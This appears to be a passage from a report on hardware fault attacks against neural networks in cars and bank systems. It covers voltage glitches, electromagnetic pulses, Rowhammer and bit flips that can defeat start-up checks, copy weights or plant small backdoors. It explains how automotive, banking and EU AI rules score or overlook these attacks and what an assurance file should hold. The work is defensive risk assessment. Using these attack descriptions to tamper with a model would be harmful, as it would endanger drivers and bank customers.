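| Using leftover debug ports | Reading memory through a port | Follow good development practice and test |
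| Malicious messages inside the car | Devices that unlock self-driving | Consider ways to detect them |
| Hardware built to enable an attack | A hardware Trojan | Follow good development practice |

The list doesn't mention glitching, bit flips or neural networks, which makes them easier to overlook. A carmaker still has to consider them, because the assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk".

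After approval, the carmaker must monitor attacks until no car of that type is still in use, report to the authority at least once a year, and fix serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe". Its cars must also record data that investigators can use to analyse an attack. This data is particularly useful for hardware faults, since a restart can erase a corrupted weight.

The authority also has to test a vehicle, but it only takes samples and concentrates on risks that the carmaker has rated as high. A low rating can therefore mean that neither the carmaker nor the authority tests an attack.

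### Four failures a year

ISO 26262 can set numerical targets for random faults because engineers can estimate how often components fail. Its hardware part, ISO (2018), requires them to calculate the rate of dangerous random failures. Texas Instruments (2020) gives the limit for safety level D as 10 failures in a billion hours, or 10^−8 an hour. Infineon, another chipmaker, gives the same figure but labels it a "possible source" for the target, which suggests that a company can justify a different one.

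If a million cars each drive for one hour a day and just meet this target, the expected number of dangerous failures is

10^−8 × 1,000,000 × 365 = 3.65

or about 3.7 a year in the whole fleet. Few of these need end in a crash, because the driver or a backup may cope. The figure also applies to one safety goal, such as "don't brake without a reason", so a car with several such goals could have more failures.

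The target doesn't limit the network's ordinary mistakes either. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies the limit of 10^−8 per hour to image classifiers and warns that a classifier with typical accuracy would misclassify a great many images in a self-driving car.

An attacker can choose when a fault happens. In Jha and colleagues' simulations, only 68 of 7,200 frames were dangerous. A random one-frame fault would hit one of them about 1% of the time, but an attacker could target them.

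Backups also give less protection against an attacker than the calculation suggests. Suppose a main computer and its backup each fail at random once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8

and the car meets the target. But if both computers share a power line, an attacker who disturbs that line can make them fail together. The multiplication no longer applies.

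A car's checks must also cover nearly all dangerous faults, and Texas Instruments gives the minimum as 99% for level D. If a check catches 99 of 100 equally likely faults, it misses a random fault 1% of the time, but an attacker who knows which fault it misses, and can cause that fault, will get past it every time.

The failure-rate target would be hard to extend to cover attacks. Components wear out at fairly steady rates, but the number of attacks can jump from none to thousands when someone publishes a method. Cybersecurity engineers therefore estimate how difficult an attack is instead of how often it will happen.

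### Scoring a voltage glitch

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. The most detailed one calculates an attack potential by awarding points for what the attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values:

| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
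| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built types 9 |

An attack's feasibility is high if its total is 0 to 13, medium if it is 14 to 19, low if it is 20 to 24, and very low if it is 25 or more.

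A voltage glitch can defeat the start-up check on a driving computer such as Tesla's. Breier and Hou derived reference values for this type of attack from published experiments. In one experiment, researchers needed about three days and 300,000 glitches to copy all the software from a car's instrument cluster. The values assume a chip with no specific protection against glitches.

| | First attacker, own car | Later attacker, own car | Later attacker, repair shop | Later attacker, someone else's car |
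|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The first attacker must be an expert and may need up to a month to find the weakness. Once the method is public, a proficient attacker can repeat it within a week. This lowers the score from 14 to 8 and raises the rating from medium to high, even though the chip has not changed.

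The jump can be much larger. If the first attacker had needed two months, the time would have scored 17 instead of 4, making the total 27 and the feasibility very low. Publication would move the rating from the bottom of the scale to the top. Breier and Hou find a jump of this size when an electromagnetic pulse is used against a start-up check. The attack scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a later one.

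They therefore recommend scoring every attack as if someone else had already worked it out. Cars can stay on the road for well over ten years, which leaves plenty of time for a method to become public. Smartcard testers already give separate scores for discovering an attack and repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction.

Attacks on a neural network complicate the scoring because an attacker must know the weights to choose damaging bits. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) bases the points for knowledge on whether an attack is white-box, black-box or in between. Suppose an attack scores 8 before the points for knowledge are added, and the carmaker treats the weights as strictly confidential, which adds 11. The total is 19, which is medium. If someone copies the weights from one car and publishes them, the total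 falls to 8. Breier and Hou would score the knowledge as public from the start unless the carmaker can show that nobody could get it from a spare unit.

These scores are less precise than they look, because Breier and Hou chose the reference values themselves and haven't tested whether other engineers would choose the same ones. A score also measures only how difficult an attack is. The method rates a glitch that lets owners change their own cars' software as highly feasible, but that doesn't mean anyone will use it to cause a crash.

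### Two methods that ignore the chip

The standard's other two methods are simpler. One is based only on where the attacker has to be, so an attack over a network rates high and any attack that needs physical access rates very low.

The other uses part of CVSS, a widely used scoring system for software weaknesses. It multiplies four factors:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on where the attacker is, C on how complex the attack is, P on the access rights it needs, and U on whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20. Even if the attack is as easy as possible in every other way, the result is

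8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

Physical attacks never score above 1.05, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low. Breier and Hou point out that a key accessible through an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip, even if the key behind the port works in every car of that model.

Engineers then combine feasibility with the possible harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example, an attack with very low feasibility gets a value of at most 2, however severe the harm. Breier and Hou say that companies commonly act on values of 3 or more. In their hypothetical design for a computer that connects a car's internal networks, both simple methods would have led to no action on any of seven physical attacks, while Breier and Hou's own rules called for a fix or a test in five.

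Some physical attacks deserve a low priority. If a fault can only make a control unit restart, the carmaker would learn little from testing it, because an attacker who can reach the unit can more easily stop it communicating by flooding its CAN bus with messages. This argument doesn't apply to a glitch that defeats the start-up check or copies the weights, because flooding the bus does neither.

Breier and Hou also examined ten published hardware attacks on car components. In seven, the attackers got in through a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. None of the ten disturbed a neural network's calculations. Breier and Hou chose the examples deliberately, and all were successful attacks, so the counts don't show how common each type is. The counts do support protecting the start-up check and debug ports before guarding against faults during inference.

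### PINs, keys and weights

In banking, the strictest hardware rules protect PINs and cryptographic keys. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the card companies, sets requirements for devices that accept PINs. A payment terminal has to detect when someone opens it and erase its secrets. It also has to stay secure at voltages and temperatures outside its normal range, which covers some kinds of glitch attack. Laboratories score attacks on terminals in points, as in ISO/SAE 21434, but they score discovering an attack and repeating it separately.

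FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the protected devices in which banks and others keep keys. It has four levels of physical security:

1. The module uses ordinary production-quality components.
2. It shows visible signs if someone has tampered with it.
3. It erases its secrets if someone opens a cover, and its maker has to deal with abnormal voltages and temperatures.
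4. It detects attempts to break in from any direction and has to protect against fault injection.

Level 4 is unusual in explicitly requiring the maker to defend against fault injection, but it applies only to the module. A bank can keep the key that decrypts its fraud model in such a module, but to use the model, the server still has to decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of a processor or GPU. The module does not protect that memory from a Rowhammer attack.

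Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to identify the hardware, software and data they depend on, protect them, watch for unusual activity and report major incidents. The most important firms must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. A fraud model's weights would presumably count as data to protect. DORA doesn't specifically require tests for bit flips, so a bank that never considers them could pass its other tests and still have a vulnerable model.

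DORA is more directly useful when a bank rents its servers. The contract must name the countries or regions where the provider will process the data. For important functions, it must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the provider. The bank could use that right to find out who can open the machines and whether anyone would notice an interposer on the memory bus. The bank also needs a plan for leaving the provider, which would help if the chipmaker couldn't fix a weakness.

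| Rule | Keys and PINs | A model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| PCI device requirements | Protected against physical attack | Not covered as such |
| FIPS 140-3 | Keys protected inside the module | Not covered once loaded for inference |
| DORA | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms |
| US model-risk guidance | Not its subject | Covers performance, not tampering |
| EU AI Act | Not its subject | Credit scoring covered, fraud detection mostly not |

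### What supervisors expect of models

US bank supervisors also publish guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions that rely on a model. For 15 years the main document was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

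The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It applies to neural networks used for fraud detection and credit but excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

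The model-risk guidance for banks doesn't cover hardware tampering. It attributes a model's risk to factors such as complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but this check can't detect a bit that flips later. They then monitor the model's performance in case customers, products or markets change.

Some of this advice could still expose an attack. The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. For a fraud model, this means counting the frauds that customers report afterwards, which could reveal even a small backdoor over time. But the bank might conclude that fraudsters had changed their methods, and retrain the model without checking the hardware.

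The guidance doesn't count fixed rules as models, so it doesn't cover a simple spending limit. A bank needs other controls to make sure nobody has changed such a limit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity rules require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The Act's examples include poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name hardware faults, but the general wording seems broad enough to cover them, and the Act's introduction mentions weaknesses in the underlying computing infrastructure. It is less clear whether the requirement covers attacks by insiders with authorised access, such as a bank's own administrator.

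Only some of a bank's networks come under this duty. A network that scores people's loan applications does, because the Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category, so the duty generally does not cover a network that scores payments for fraud. It also generally does not cover a network that compares a customer's face with an identity document, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems leaves out those that only confirm a person's identity.

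The Act affects cars only indirectly. Most of its high-risk requirements don't apply to vehicles that need type approval. Instead, the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

In 2026, EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

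### Guidance on attacks against AI

Companies can find more detail in voluntary guidance on AI security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks mainly into evasion (adversarial examples), poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse. It mentions side channels and Rowhammer as ways to steal a model, but it has no main category for faults that change a network's answers. A company that used these categories as a checklist could therefore miss such faults.

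The European standards body ETSI has published a report on the role of hardware in AI security. It covers hardware weaknesses that can make attacks on AI worse, so it is closer to the subject of hardware attacks. But the report is for information only and sets no requirements that a product must meet.

### What an assurance file would contain

A company can fill these gaps by including hardware faults in its assurance file, the evidence that a product is safe and secure enough. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on building an assurance argument for AI and another on reviewing it while the cars are in use. UN Regulation 155 requires the approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after production ends.

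**Threat model.** The file should describe who could reach the hardware, for how long, and what they would gain. Breier and Hou include owners and people who buy spare units, whom engineers can easily forget. They also recommend listing every secret and every security decision, such as the start-up check, and checking whether the debug ports on finished products are closed. For a neural network, the secrets should include the weights and the key that decrypts them. The file should also identify the scaling factors and the program around the network, because a flipped bit in either can do more harm than one in an 8-bit weight. A bank should also list who can open its servers and who can run programs on them.

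The file should record which secrets are the same in every product. Breier and Hou require stronger evidence when a successful attack would reach beyond one car or defeat a check that other protections depend on. If such an attack could also cause major or severe harm, the company needs test results that its own engineers can review. For an attack confined to one car, a summary of a supplier's tests is enough, unless someone has published a similar attack. A driving network's weights are normally the same in every car with the same software, so an attack that copies them would usually require the stronger evidence.

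The company should test the production board with its final software and network, using both voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses. If the threat model includes an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory, it should also use lasers. These tests are needed because listing protections doesn't show that they work. Breier and Hou cite a test in which a check for single flipped bits failed against a laser, because the laser typically flipped several neighbouring bits.

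Until those results exist, Breier and Hou would assume the chip does not resist the attack. In their example, they score a power-measurement attack on a car's message keys at 8 without evidence of resistance, which gives the highest risk value, 5. A supplier's test summary raises the score to 27 and lowers the risk to 2.

The number of attempts matters as much as the result. The glitch on Tesla's Hardware 4 worked about once in 206 attempts. A tester who had already found the right settings but tried only 100 times would have had a 61% chance of seeing no success:

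(1 − 1/206)^100 = 0.61

After 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing the weakness would be under 1%. The file should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how much of the chip they covered, and which moments they covered. A quick search of the Intel stick, for example, could easily have missed its few vulnerable spots.

The results should also distinguish wrong answers from computer crashes, and show how each affects the car. Engineers can use a traffic simulator to replay the faults they observed, as Jha and colleagues did with simulated faults. A bank that can't aim pulses at a rented server can flip bits in a copy of its model and check whether its alarms respond.

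For each fault-detection check, the file should give the share of harmful faults the check caught, how often it raised false alarms, and how long it took to respond. If a car checks its network against a reference picture once a second, it can travel almost 30 metres at motorway speed before it detects a fault. The tests should include an attacker who knows how the check works and tries to avoid it. The file should also show that the computer saves a record of a failed check before it reloads the weights.

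**A plan for faults that nobody can patch.** An update can't repair a start-up program built into the chip, or the memory encryption in Intel's existing server processors, but the company can often limit the damage. Breier and Hou suggest giving each car its own keys, so that a key stolen from one doesn't work in others, or redesigning the system so that the car no longer holds a shared secret. Separate keys don't limit the damage from stolen weights, because the cars still share the same weights.

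The plan should state when the company will switch off a function, replace the computer or, for a bank, move the model to another machine. It should also list the events that reopen the assessment. Breier and Hou include a change in the design or the likely attackers, a new secret or security decision, and a published attack on the same family of chips. Such an attack can immediately raise a rating from "very low" to "high" for cars the company sold years before.
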